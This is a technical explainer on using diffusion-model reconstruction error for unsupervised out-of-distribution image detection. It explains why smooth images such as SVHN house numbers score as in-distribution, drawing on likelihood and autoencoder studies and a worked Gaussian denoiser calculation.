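# Diffusion reconstruction error as an anomaly signal, and why it misses smooth images

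## How a diffusion model reconstructs an image, and how the error becomes a score

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by removing noise. To train it, an algorithm adds random noise to images of one kind, such as faces or photographs of house numbers, and adjusts the network to recover the originals as closely as it can. The trained network can then produce a new image of the same kind by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many steps.

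The same network can restore an existing image. Researchers add noise to the image, use the model to remove it, and measure the difference between the result and the original, called the reconstruction error. If the model was trained on faces, it should restore a face closely. It should make any other kind of image more like a face, which produces a large error. Since at least 2022, researchers have used a large error as a sign that an image is unlike the training images. A known weakness is that smooth, simple images tend to have a small error whether or not they resemble the training images.

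### Detection without labels

The task is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether an image comes from the kind of data the model trained on (in-distribution) or not (OOD). In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) give the example of a doctor who mistakenly feeds a chest X-ray into a brain tumour detector. The detector will probably still return a prediction, but it will be meaningless. An OOD check could reject the X-ray before it reaches the detector.

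Some OOD detectors learn from extra information: sample OOD images, or class labels for the in-distribution ones. Sample OOD images help a great deal as long as future strange images resemble the samples, which nobody can guarantee. Unsupervised detection does without both. In the definition that Liu and colleagues use, the detector has only unlabelled images from the distribution of interest, and it must assign each new image $x$ a score $s(x)$, where a higher score means that $x$ is more likely to come from somewhere else. (To get a yes or no out of this, the user must also pick a threshold.)

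Reconstruction error is one candidate for $s(x)$. The idea predates diffusion models and comes from autoencoders, which are networks that learn to output their own input. To prevent the network from simply copying the image, designers put a bottleneck in the middle, usually a layer that holds far fewer numbers than the image contains. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. A middle layer of 64 numbers cannot hold them all, so training pushes the network to use those 64 for regularities that the training images share. The network should therefore reconstruct an image without those regularities poorly.

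The bottleneck's width is hard to choose. According to *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022), the network reconstructs even in-distribution images badly if the bottleneck is too narrow, and learns to copy everything, including OOD images, if it is too wide. The right width varies from dataset to dataset, and changing it means training a new network.

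Another way to stop a network from merely copying its input is to corrupt the input and train the network to undo the corruption, which gives a denoising autoencoder. In *Diffusion models are autoencoders*, Sander Dieleman (2022) argues that diffusion models are essentially denoising autoencoders. He notes that, unlike the older kind, a single diffusion network handles many noise levels and needs no narrow layer in the middle.

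### Noising and denoising

Let $x$ be a clean image, as a list of pixel values, and let $z$ be a list of the same length whose entries are independent random draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noisy copy is

$$x_\sigma = x + \sigma z .$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, build their account on this additive form. Much of the OOD literature instead uses the form from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, usually shortened to DDPM. There a timestep $t$, running from 1 to 1000, stands for the noise level, and the image shrinks as the noise grows:

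$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, z .$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $1-\beta_s$ over all steps $s$ up to $t$, and it falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ increases. Dividing the equation by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ recovers the additive form, with $\sigma = \sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$. Ho and colleagues increase $\beta$ linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 and scale pixel values to run from −1 to 1. Under that schedule, $\sigma$ is about 0.34 at $t = 100$, 0.95 at $t = 250$, 3.4 at $t = 500$ and 157 at $t = 1000$.

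A timestep therefore indicates a noise level only if the schedule is known. Graham and colleagues report a linear schedule from 0.0015 to 0.0195, which puts $t = 100$ at $\sigma \approx 0.52$, about 1.5 times the noise level in the original DDPM at the same timestep. Notation also varies, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai et al., 2025) uses $\bar\alpha$ for the square root of the DDPM $\bar\alpha$.

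The denoiser $D$ takes a noisy image and its noise level and returns an estimate of the clean image. Training minimises the average squared error over training images and random noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(x + \sigma z;\sigma) - x\rVert^2 .$$

Many different clean images could have led to the same noisy one, and the denoiser has to return a single answer for all of them. Suppose it returns $d$, and write $m$ for the average of the candidate images, each weighted by its probability given the noisy image. Then the expected squared error splits into two parts:

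$$\mathbb{E}\big(\lVert d - x\rVert^2 \mid x_\sigma\big) = \lVert d - m\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\big(\lVert m - x\rVert^2 \mid x_\sigma\big).$$

The second part does not depend on $d$, so the best choice is $d = m$, the posterior mean $\mathbb{E}(x \mid x_\sigma)$, which a well-trained denoiser approximates. The second part is the sum of the variances in the posterior covariance. It measures how widely the candidates spread around their mean, and no denoiser can remove it.

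DDPM networks usually output an estimate $\epsilon_\theta$ of the noise instead of the image, and their training loss is $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$, averaged over timesteps as well. This changes less than it might seem to. Anyone who has the noisy image and an estimate of the noise can subtract one from the other:

$$\hat x = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

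*The Principles of Diffusion Models* treats the two versions as mathematically equivalent. The formulas date from 2020 and 2022, but the field has not replaced them. Dieleman's May 2026 post, *Learning the integral of a diffusion model*, still starts from a denoiser that predicts the expected clean image.

The training loss involves only training images. For a noisy image of an unfamiliar kind, the posterior mean is still well defined, but the network was trained on few or no similar inputs, so its output may differ noticeably from that mean.

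### One step, or the whole way back

There are two ways to get a restoration out of a denoiser, and they give quite different pictures.

The quick way to reconstruct an image is to apply the denoiser once. Consider an "image" of one pixel that is either black (−1) or white (+1) with equal probability, a distribution that Karras and colleagues also use to illustrate sampling. Suppose we add noise with $\sigma = 1$ and the noisy value is 0.5. White is then $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable as black, so the probabilities are 73% for white and 27% for black. The posterior mean is $0.73 - 0.27 = 0.46$, a light grey that never occurs in the data. In a full-sized image, the same averaging removes edges and texture wherever the possible clean images disagree, so the result looks blurred. *The geometry of diffusion guidance* (2023) explains that at the very highest noise levels the estimate is roughly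 the mean of the whole dataset. Karras and colleagues computed the ideal denoiser for CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, directly from the training images, and its output approached the dataset mean as the noise grew.

The slower method runs the whole reverse process. The sampler uses the denoiser's estimate to move to a slightly lower noise level, computes a new estimate, and repeats until no noise remains. Dieleman divides samplers into stochastic ones, which draw fresh random numbers at every step, and deterministic ones, which follow a single fixed path from each starting point. For the one-pixel image, an exact stochastic sampler starting at 0.5 ends on white 73% of the time and on black 27% of the time, while a deterministic one always ends on white. Neither ends on grey, and for the same reason the full process returns something sharp when applied to real images.

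The sharper image from a full stochastic run has a larger expected squared error than the one-step estimate. In the one-pixel example, the one-step estimate has an expected squared error of 0.79, averaged over both possible true values, and a full run has 1.57, which is exactly double before rounding. The doubling holds for any exact stochastic sampler on in-distribution images, because the restored image and the true one are then two independent draws from the same set of candidates. A large error after a full run may therefore mean that the image is out of distribution, or only that the noise left many candidates plausible.

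Papers use different restoration methods. Ho and colleagues measured distortion with the one-step estimate and noted that a stochastic reconstruction would also have been valid but harder to evaluate. Graham and colleagues ran a fast multi-step sampler from the chosen noise level down to zero. Error values from the one-step estimate and the multi-step sampler are not comparable.

### Noise as a bottleneck

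Noise destroys information, so the noise level can act as a bottleneck, like the narrow layer in an autoencoder. The user can set the noise level at test time, so one trained network covers every bottleneck width. Graham and colleagues base their method on this practical advantage.

The reconstruction error can reflect how well an input fits what the model learned only at intermediate noise levels. With almost no noise, the best restoration is close to a copy of the input, so the error is small whatever the image shows. Overwhelming noise hides the input completely, and the output is a dataset average (after one step) or a fresh sample (after a full run).

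At intermediate noise levels, whether a feature survives depends on its size. Dieleman explains this informally by the number of pixels that carry evidence for the feature. At $\sigma = 1$, the noise on a single pixel has standard deviation 1, but the noise on the average of an 8 by 8 patch has only 1/8, because averaging 64 independent values divides the standard deviation by 8. A pale sky above a dark field survives that amount of noise, while the grain of a wooden door does not. Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern when they sampled several restorations from the same noisy face. When $t$ was small, the restorations agreed on all but fine details, and when $t$ was large, they shared only large-scale features.

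The useful range of noise levels may be fairly narrow. Karras and colleagues compared the loss at each level before and after training and found that training could reduce it substantially only at intermediate levels. At low levels the noise was too faint to detect and removing it hardly mattered, while at high levels the correct output was close to the dataset average anyway.

Graham and colleagues tested a model trained on house numbers. Its restorations of house numbers still resembled the inputs at noise levels up to $t = 500$ or 600. Restorations of photographs of other things began to look different from the originals after $t = 100$, and by $t = 400$ almost no resemblance was left. Above roughly $t = 700$, the outputs looked like new samples regardless of input. This suggests that noise levels between about 100 and 600 can separate house numbers from other images for this model. However,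 that range comes from looking at a few example images, and the model had learned simple images and was given more detailed ones, which is easier than the reverse. They suspect that the range moves to higher noise for larger images, and they combine errors from many noise levels instead of choosing one.

### Measuring the difference

Once there is an input $x$ and a restoration $\hat x$, someone has to decide what counts as a difference. Three measures are common. The simplest is the pixel error, or mean squared error (MSE), over the $N$ pixel values:

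$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\hat x_i)^2 .$$

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images by their mean brightness $\mu$, their variance $s^2$ and their covariance $s_{x\hat x}$, and then averages over windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat x}+c_1)(2s_{x\hat x}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat x}^2+c_1)(s_x^2+s_{\hat x}^2+c_2)} .$$

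The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the fraction stable. Identical images have an SSIM of 1, so an error score has to be something like $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$.

Two restorations with the same MSE can have very different SSIM scores. For example, the original might be a fine checkerboard of greys with values 0.3 and 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. One restoration keeps the pattern but makes every pixel 0.2 brighter, and another replaces it with a uniform 0.5. Both have an MSE of 0.04, but with the usual SSIM constants for this scale, the brightened version has an SSIM of about 0.95 and the uniform one about 0.02.

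The third measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), passes both images through a pretrained image network, takes the activations at several layers, and adds up weighted squared differences between them. A higher value means the images look less alike. Graham and colleagues use AlexNet, an early image classifier, as the network. LPIPS tracks human judgements of similarity well, but a detector that uses it depends on what the pretrained network learned from its own training images as well as on the diffusion model.

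Whichever measure supplies the score, papers mostly use a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), to report how well it separates two sets of images. The AUROC is the chance that a random OOD image scores higher than a random in-distribution image, with ties counting half. Suppose four in-distribution images have errors of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and five OOD images have errors of 4, 6, 8, 15 and 25. The OOD image has the higher error in three of the 20 possible pairs (15 is above 10, and 25 is above 10 and 20), so the AUROC is 3/20, or 0.15.

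An uninformative score would give 0.5. At 0.15, the score is informative but ranks the images in reverse, so a detector that flags high errors will mostly flag the wrong ones. Reversing the score would give 0.85 on these nine images, but it would work poorly in practice. The reversed detector would miss any OOD image that the model restores badly, which is the case the method was designed to catch, and in unsupervised detection nobody knows beforehand which kind of OOD image will appear.

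### The image collections

Most of the experiments use a few small public datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including aeroplanes, frogs and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, at the same size, in 100 classes. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains 32 by 32 colour crops from Google Street View, typically showing one or two digits on a plain background. CelebA contains about 200,000 celebrity faces, which Graham and colleagues shrink to 32 by 32 to match the others. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits. Two later datasets, FashionMNIST and KMNIST, use the same format for items of clothing and handwritten Japanese characters respectively.

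"CIFAR-10 against SVHN" means that the model was trained on CIFAR-10 and the OOD images came from SVHN. Swapping the two datasets makes a different test, often with a very different result. Liu and colleagues follow the usual procedure of training on the first dataset's training split, then scoring the test splits of both datasets. This assumes that the first dataset's training and test splits come from the same distribution.

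The SVHN training and test splits apparently do not come from the same distribution. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, compared random subsets of 10,000 images using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images lie in the feature space of a pretrained classifier. The FID was 3.3 between two separate subsets of the SVHN training split, but 16.7 between a training subset and a test subset. For CIFAR-10 both distances were 5.2. The discrepancy in SVHN vanished when they pooled its 73,257 training and 26,032 test images, shuffled them and split them again.

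The official test images also seem to be easier. A diffusion model trained on the official training split assigned higher likelihood to the test images than to its training images. With the reshuffled split, the training images had the higher likelihood, as expected. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the test images lie within the training distribution but cluster in its simple part. The difference hardly affects classifiers, which may be why it went undetected for so long.

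This matters whenever SVHN is the training set. The in-distribution test images are then simpler than the ones the model learned from, and their reconstruction errors are probably lower than those of typical SVHN images. That would raise the AUROC against a more detailed OOD set such as CIFAR-10, even though the detector is no better. Xiao and colleagues measured likelihoods, not reconstruction errors, so the size of the effect is unknown. Repeating the tests on their published reshuffled split, SVHN-Remix, would measure it. When CIFAR-10 is the training set and SVHN is the OOD set, the mismatch probably lowers the AUROC, because the OOD images come from the simpler test split and are likely to have lower errors than a representative sample of SVHN.

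## Earlier models that accepted house numbers: likelihoods and autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10

Researchers found the problem with house numbers several years before anyone used diffusion models as detectors. Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2022. They are still useful because models that work in quite different ways failed on the same pair of datasets, which suggests that the cause is not specific to diffusion.

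### Higher likelihood for the wrong images

Many generative models can assign a probability density, or likelihood, to any image. Training raises the likelihood of the training images. The density must integrate to one over all possible images, so it cannot be high everywhere, and unfamiliar images should receive low values. A detector could then reject images with low likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea on three kinds of model. Glow is a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible transformations that turns an image into Gaussian noise and yields an exact likelihood. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder with a random middle layer. They trained each kind on CIFAR-10, and all three assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers in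 SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images.

Glow averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN test images. Bits per dimension is $-\log_2$ of an image's likelihood, divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a more likely image. The gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 values.

A Glow model trained on SVHN reached 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images. The model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains no house numbers, was only 0.33 bits worse. House numbers apparently take few bits to encode under either model, and this reduction outweighs the extra bits the CIFAR-10 model needs for unfamiliar images.

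The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so a few outliers could not explain the result. The gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 likelihoods was present throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models barely changed it. Glow models trained on CelebA or on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to the kind of images they were trained on. The CIFAR-10 model assigned an even higher likelihood to a uniform grey image, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

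### Likelihood and compressed size

Uniform grey is about as simple as an image can be. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) proposed that an image's simplicity generally raises its likelihood. To measure complexity, they losslessly compressed each image with PNG or one of two other formats, and divided the number of bits in the compressed file by the number of values in the image. They compared this measure with the likelihoods from Glow and PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, across 12 image collections.

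Likelihood fell as compressed size rose. The correlation was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the model and the compressor, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. These correlations cover all the collections together, including solid colours and pure noise. Those extreme cases probably make the correlations stronger than they would be among ordinary photographs.

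On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.083 with both models. PNG file size alone, with larger files counted as more likely to be OOD, gave a similarly poor 0.077.

Serrà and colleagues suggest that file size could replace likelihood with almost the same results, but their figures support this only for the simplest datasets. Likelihood gave 0.62 and file size 0.41 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, and about 0.60 and 0.36 on CIFAR-10 against traffic signs. The trained models had learned something about CIFAR-10 that a compressor does not contain, but too little to offset the simplicity of house numbers. Likelihoods from diffusion models also depend strongly on image complexity, according to *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023).

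### Autoencoders that copy

Scoring by reconstruction error has the same problem as scoring by likelihood, even though an ordinary autoencoder computes no likelihood over images. When Graham and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 and scored images by pixel error, the AUROC against SVHN was 0.032, even lower than the 0.061 they got from Glow's likelihood. They also tried a memory-augmented autoencoder (MemAE), which has to build its output from a limited bank of learned patterns. This should make unfamiliar images harder to reconstruct, but the AUROC was only 0.042.

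*Bayesian Autoencoders* (Yong, Pearce and Brintrup, 2020) tested reconstructions as a way to detect anomalies. A Bayesian autoencoder uses many plausible settings of the network's weights instead of one, so it produces several reconstructions of each image, and their disagreement can serve as a second anomaly score. With squared error as the score, the plain, variational and Bayesian autoencoders all had AUROCs between 0.038 and 0.094 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Disagreement between reconstructions did no better than chance, and in the Bayesian versions it usually scored CIFAR-10 images as more anomalous than SVHN images.

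The reconstructed house numbers closely resembled the originals. Yong and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned to copy their input instead of learning what CIFAR-10 images have in common, and that adding sparsity and regularisation did not stop it. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, likewise found that a VAE and a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructed SVHN images well. (For Glow this is no surprise, since its transformations are reversible.)

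The middle layer in Yong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks held only 100 numbers. That is a tight limit for a photograph of a frog, but probably not for a blurry digit on a plain background, which a few broad patches of colour describe quite well. Narrowing the layer further would worsen the frog's reconstruction before the digit's.

### Swapping the two datasets

The same methods appear to work very well when SVHN is the training set. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained Glow and RealNVP, an earlier flow, on each dataset and tested them against the other. The table lists their AUROCs beside those for autoencoders. It also includes the greyscale pair FashionMNIST and MNIST, in which MNIST's handwritten digits are the simpler images. A dash marks a direction that the source does not report.

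| Source | Score | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST against MNIST | MNIST against FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues | Glow likelihood | 0.061 | 0.990 | 0.085 | – |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Glow likelihood | 0.055 | 0.991 | 0.133 | 1.000 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | RealNVP likelihood | 0.060 | 0.984 | 0.108 | 1.000 |
| Graham and colleagues | Autoencoder, pixel error | 0.032 | 0.994 | 0.750 | – |
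| Graham and colleagues | MemAE, pixel error | 0.042 | 0.986 | 0.569 | – |
| Yong and colleagues | Autoencoder, squared error | 0.038 | 0.972 | 0.978 | 0.999 |

An AUROC of 0.99 on SVHN against CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that a method has learned what house numbers look like, because a score that ignores the training data, such as PNG file size, can also do well. Swapping the two datasets changes such a score's AUROC from $a$ to $1-a$, because the pairs of images it ranked correctly now count as incorrect, and vice versa. File size scored 0.077 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so it would score about 0.92 on SVHN against CIFAR-10. A paper that reports only this direction makes its method look better than it is.

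Adding the results for the two directions gives a rough check of whether a score depends on the training data. The sum is exactly 1 for a score that does not depend on it and 2 for a perfect detector. It is 1.03 for Graham and colleagues' autoencoder and 1.05 for their Glow model, so the choice of training dataset made very little difference to how these scores ranked the images.

As with colour images, models trained on one dataset in the MNIST family can assign higher likelihood to another. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model, trained on FashionMNIST, averaged 2.958 bits per dimension on FashionMNIST test images and 1.833 on MNIST, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Reconstruction error is less consistent. Yong and colleagues' plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.978 with squared error, but only 0.230 with binary cross-entropy, another common training loss. The difference comes from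 the loss itself, because cross-entropy for a perfectly restored pixel is zero if the pixel is black or white, but 0.69 if it is mid-grey. MNIST images are mostly black, so they get low scores however well the network restores them.

Cross-entropy also gave about 0.60 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but the same autoencoder design scored 0.44 with the datasets swapped. The two numbers again add up to little more than 1, so the 0.60 is weak evidence of even a partial repair.

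The 0.978 is a useful exception because it shows that an image can compress to a small file and still have a large pixel error. An MNIST digit compresses well because most of it is empty, but its strokes are bright and sharp, and they fall where a shirt has no edges. A network trained on clothing may blur or misplace them, and because the contrast is so high, each mistake adds a lot of squared error. House numbers have softer edges, so they probably compress well and have a small pixel error.

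### Competing explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that the failure comes from a difference in variance. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them, so in their phrase it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The same effect occurs with single numbers instead of images. A Gaussian fitted to data with mean 0 and variance 1 gives that data an average log-likelihood (in natural logarithms) of −1.42. It gives data with mean 0 and variance 0.25 a higher average, −1.04, because those values stay closer to its peak. A Gaussian fitted to the narrower data gives that data −0.73 and the wider data −2.23, so the ranking is correct. The variance explanation therefore predicts that models trained on CIFAR-10 will assign higher likelihoods to SVHN, while models trained on SVHN will rank the two datasets correctly. It also predicts that fading an image towards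 grey should raise its likelihood, which Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed for both datasets.

Their derivation covers only a restricted type of flow and uses an approximation they call crude. Two of Serrà and colleagues' artificial collections suggest that the variance of individual pixels cannot be the main cause in general. One contains images of a single random colour, and the other contains images whose pixel values are all drawn independently at random. Any given pixel has the same mean and variance in both collections, and that variance (0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1) is larger than CIFAR-10's, at about 0.06. On variance alone, both collections should be less likely than CIFAR-10. Yet the PixelCNN++ model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.25 bits per dimension on the solid colours, 2.21 on CIFAR-10 test images and 8.22 on the noise. The two artificial collections differ in how pixels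 relate to their neighbours.

The complexity account explains this case. A likelihood is also a code length, since a compressor built from a model would need about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store an image of probability $p$. Any reasonable model of images should need few bits to store a solid colour, whatever it was trained on. The account therefore predicts that compressed sizes will largely determine which pairs reverse, and that subtracting the compressed size from the code length should improve detection. Serrà and colleagues went on to test this correction. They also found that likelihood rose steadily as they averaged random noise over increasingly large blocks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging reduces variance as well as complexity.

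Kirichenko and colleagues examined how flows such as RealNVP assign likelihoods. At each layer, the network uses part of the image to predict the rest, and accurate predictions raise the likelihood. In the standard design, hidden pixels alternate with visible ones like the squares of a checkerboard, so the network can predict each hidden pixel from its neighbours. A flow trained only on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well, and its predictions raised the likelihood most in areas of uniform colour. Neighbouring pixels tend to match in almost any image, especially a smooth one.

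If this is right, a flow that cannot rely on neighbouring pixels should do better. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by hiding whole regions of the image and, separately, by putting a narrow layer inside the prediction network. For flows trained on FashionMNIST and tested against MNIST, both changes gave the FashionMNIST images higher likelihoods on average, given a suitable mask or a narrow enough layer. For CelebA against SVHN, the gap shrank, but SVHN's likelihoods remained slightly higher.

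They also trained flows on features instead of pixels, using 1,792 features per image from an ImageNet classifier. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.060 to 0.733. This fits the explanation, but the classifier also brought in knowledge from a large labelled dataset, so removing local detail does not account for all of the improvement. Flows had enough capacity to separate the two datasets. A flow explicitly trained to assign low likelihood to SVHN separated it clearly from CIFAR-10, but still confused CelebA with CIFAR-10.

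A third possible explanation is that in-distribution images shouldn't be expected to have the highest likelihood. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the region of highest density from the typical set, where nearly all samples fall. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 55 units away from it because there is far more volume at that distance. An image can therefore have a high likelihood and still look nothing like a sample. On this account, OOD images may have unusually high likelihoods, and a test for unusual values in either direction should catch them. Such a test would miss an OOD set whose likelihoods happen to match those of in-distribution images.

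These accounts are compatible. The typical-set argument explains how a model can fit its training data well and still assign higher likelihood to other images, while complexity and local correlation explain why those images are so often smooth. Only the last two explanations extend naturally to autoencoders, because an autoencoder has no density but can still reproduce a plain background more easily than fur.

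## Why smooth images come back with little error: a calculation by hand

Even the best possible denoiser restores a plain background more accurately than fur. A model of images simple enough to solve by hand shows why, and also which unusual images a large error can still reveal.

### A Gaussian model of images

Any image is a weighted sum of fixed patterns, from coarse (overall brightness) to fine (a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard). Let $c_k$ be the weight of pattern $k$ in an image minus its weight in the average training image. If the patterns have unit length and are at right angles to each other, the squared error summed over these coefficients equals the squared error summed over pixels, and independent Gaussian noise of level $\sigma$ on each pixel adds independent Gaussian noise of level $\sigma$ to each coefficient.

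Suppose the coefficients are independent and Gaussian across the training images, with mean 0 and variance $L_k$. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so $L_k$ is large for coarse patterns and small for fine ones.

The denoiser receives $y_k = c_k + \sigma z_k$ and has to estimate $c_k$. If it multiplies $y_k$ by some factor $h$, its average squared error over training images is $(1-h)^2 L_k + h^2\sigma^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives

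$$h_k = \frac{L_k}{L_k+\sigma^2}.$$

For Gaussian data the posterior mean has exactly this form, so a more complicated denoiser can't do better. Engineers call this denoiser the Wiener filter.

Now take one particular image with coefficients $c_k$, from the training distribution or from anywhere else. The restored coefficient is $h_k(c_k+\sigma z_k)$, which misses the true value by $-(1-h_k)c_k + h_k\sigma z_k$. After squaring and averaging over the noise, the cross term vanishes, and the expected error of the image is

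$$\sum_k \left[(1-h_k)^2 c_k^2 + h_k^2\sigma^2\right].$$

The second term is noise the denoiser failed to remove. It is the same for every image, so only the first term differs between images. Its multiplier, $(1-h_k)^2$, is close to 0 where $L_k$ is much larger than $\sigma^2$, and close to 1 where $L_k$ is much smaller. The error therefore grows with the amount of fine detail in the image and hardly at all with coarse structure. An image without fine detail has a small first term, whether or not it resembles the training images.

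### An example with three coefficients

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose an image has one coarse, one medium and one fine coefficient, with variances 100, 1 and 0.01, and $\sigma^2 = 1$. In a "typical" image, each coefficient is one standard deviation from its mean, so $c_k^2 = L_k$ and the image's error equals the average over all training images. The anomaly is a "bright blank" image with no medium or fine detail and a coarse coefficient of 30, which is three standard deviations from the mean.

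| | Coarse | Medium | Fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance $L_k$ | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | |
| Factor $h_k$ | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.010 | |
| Multiplier $(1-h_k)^2$ | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.98 | |
| Leftover noise $h_k^2\sigma^2$ | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 1.23 |
| Error of the typical image | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.50 |
| Error of the bright blank image | 1.07 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 1.32 |

The bright blank image has a lower error than a typical training image, so a detector that flags large errors would rate it as more normal. Its extreme brightness adds only 0.08 to the coarse error, while the missing medium detail lowers the error by 0.25. The coarse coefficient would have to be more than five standard deviations from its mean before the total reached 1.50. About 61% of images drawn from the model have a larger expected error than the bright blank one, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.39.

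The likelihood does better here. Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood of an image under this model is

$$\sum_k \frac{c_k^2}{2L_k},$$

which is 1.5 for the typical image and 4.5 for the bright blank one. Dividing by $L_k$ measures each coefficient against its own usual spread, so three standard deviations count the same in a coarse pattern as in a fine one.

This advantage disappears when there are many fine coefficients. Each one adds one half to a typical image's sum and nothing to a blank image's. With eight fine coefficients, both sums are 4.5, and with more than eight, the bright blank image has the higher likelihood. Nearly all of the 3,072 coefficients in a CIFAR-10 image are finer than overall brightness.

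With 100 medium coefficients instead of one, and no fine one, the typical error is 51.0 and the bright blank image's error is 26.1. Practically every training image scores higher than the blank one. The likelihood also ranks them incorrectly, giving the typical image a score of 50.5 and the blank image 4.5. To score as high as a typical image, a blank image would need a coarse coefficient about 10 standard deviations from the mean by likelihood, and about 50 by reconstruction error.

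### Other samplers and other noise levels

The calculation so far applies the denoiser once. Running the whole reverse process does not change which of the two images has the lower error in this model. A stochastic sampler draws each coefficient from the range of values compatible with the noisy one, which adds $h_k\sigma^2$ to that coefficient's expected error, whatever the image. A deterministic sampler multiplies the noisy coefficient by $\sqrt{h_k}$ instead of $h_k$, so its expected error is $(1-\sqrt{h_k})^2c_k^2 + h_k\sigma^2$. The first term again adds less error for images without fine detail.

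The noise level matters much more. The table uses the original three coefficients again and adds a third image, an "ordinary blank", which also has no detail but has a brightness only one standard deviation from the mean.

| Score | Typical | Bright blank | Ordinary blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, $\sigma=1$ | 1.50 | 1.32 | 1.24 |
| Deterministic run, $\sigma=1$ | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| Stochastic run, $\sigma=1$ | 3.00 | 2.82 | 2.74 |
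| One step, $\sigma=10$ | 51.0 | 250.0 | 50.0 |
| Negative log-likelihood, without the constant | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

At $\sigma = 10$ the bright blank image stands out clearly, because the noise is strong enough to hide brightness as well. The denoiser moves the coarse coefficient halfway to the training average, so an extreme value comes back with a large error. For a coefficient a given number of standard deviations from its mean, the first term of the error is largest when $L_k = \sigma^2$. Each noise level therefore mainly tests patterns whose usual variation is about as large as the noise.

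The ordinary blank image goes undetected at every noise level $\sigma$. All its coefficients are at least as close to the mean as those of the typical image, so its error is never larger. House-number images probably resemble this image more than the bright one. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the average colours of house-number images are similar to those of CIFAR-10 and vary less. House-number images also have less texture.

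The calculation also explains why the opposite test succeeds, where the smoother collection is the training set. Suppose a second model is trained on images with the same coarse variance but only a tenth of the medium and fine variance. At $\sigma = 1$, a typical image from its training set has an error of 1.08, and a typical image from the first, more detailed collection has an error of 1.83. Under the first model, the errors are 1.27 for the smoother image and 1.50 for the detailed one. The smoother image has the smaller error under both models, so the ranking is correct under the second and reversed under the first.

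### Restoring is not the same as copying

The autoencoders that Yong and colleagues tested had learned to copy their input, including images of house numbers. Copying doesn't explain the diffusion result, because a diffusion model receives a noisy image and the detector compares its output with the clean one. A network that copied its input would return all of the noise. In the three-coefficient example, its error would be 3, twice that of a typical image, and it would be the same for every image. The detector would then have an AUROC of 0.5, whereas the observed AUROC is far below 0.5.

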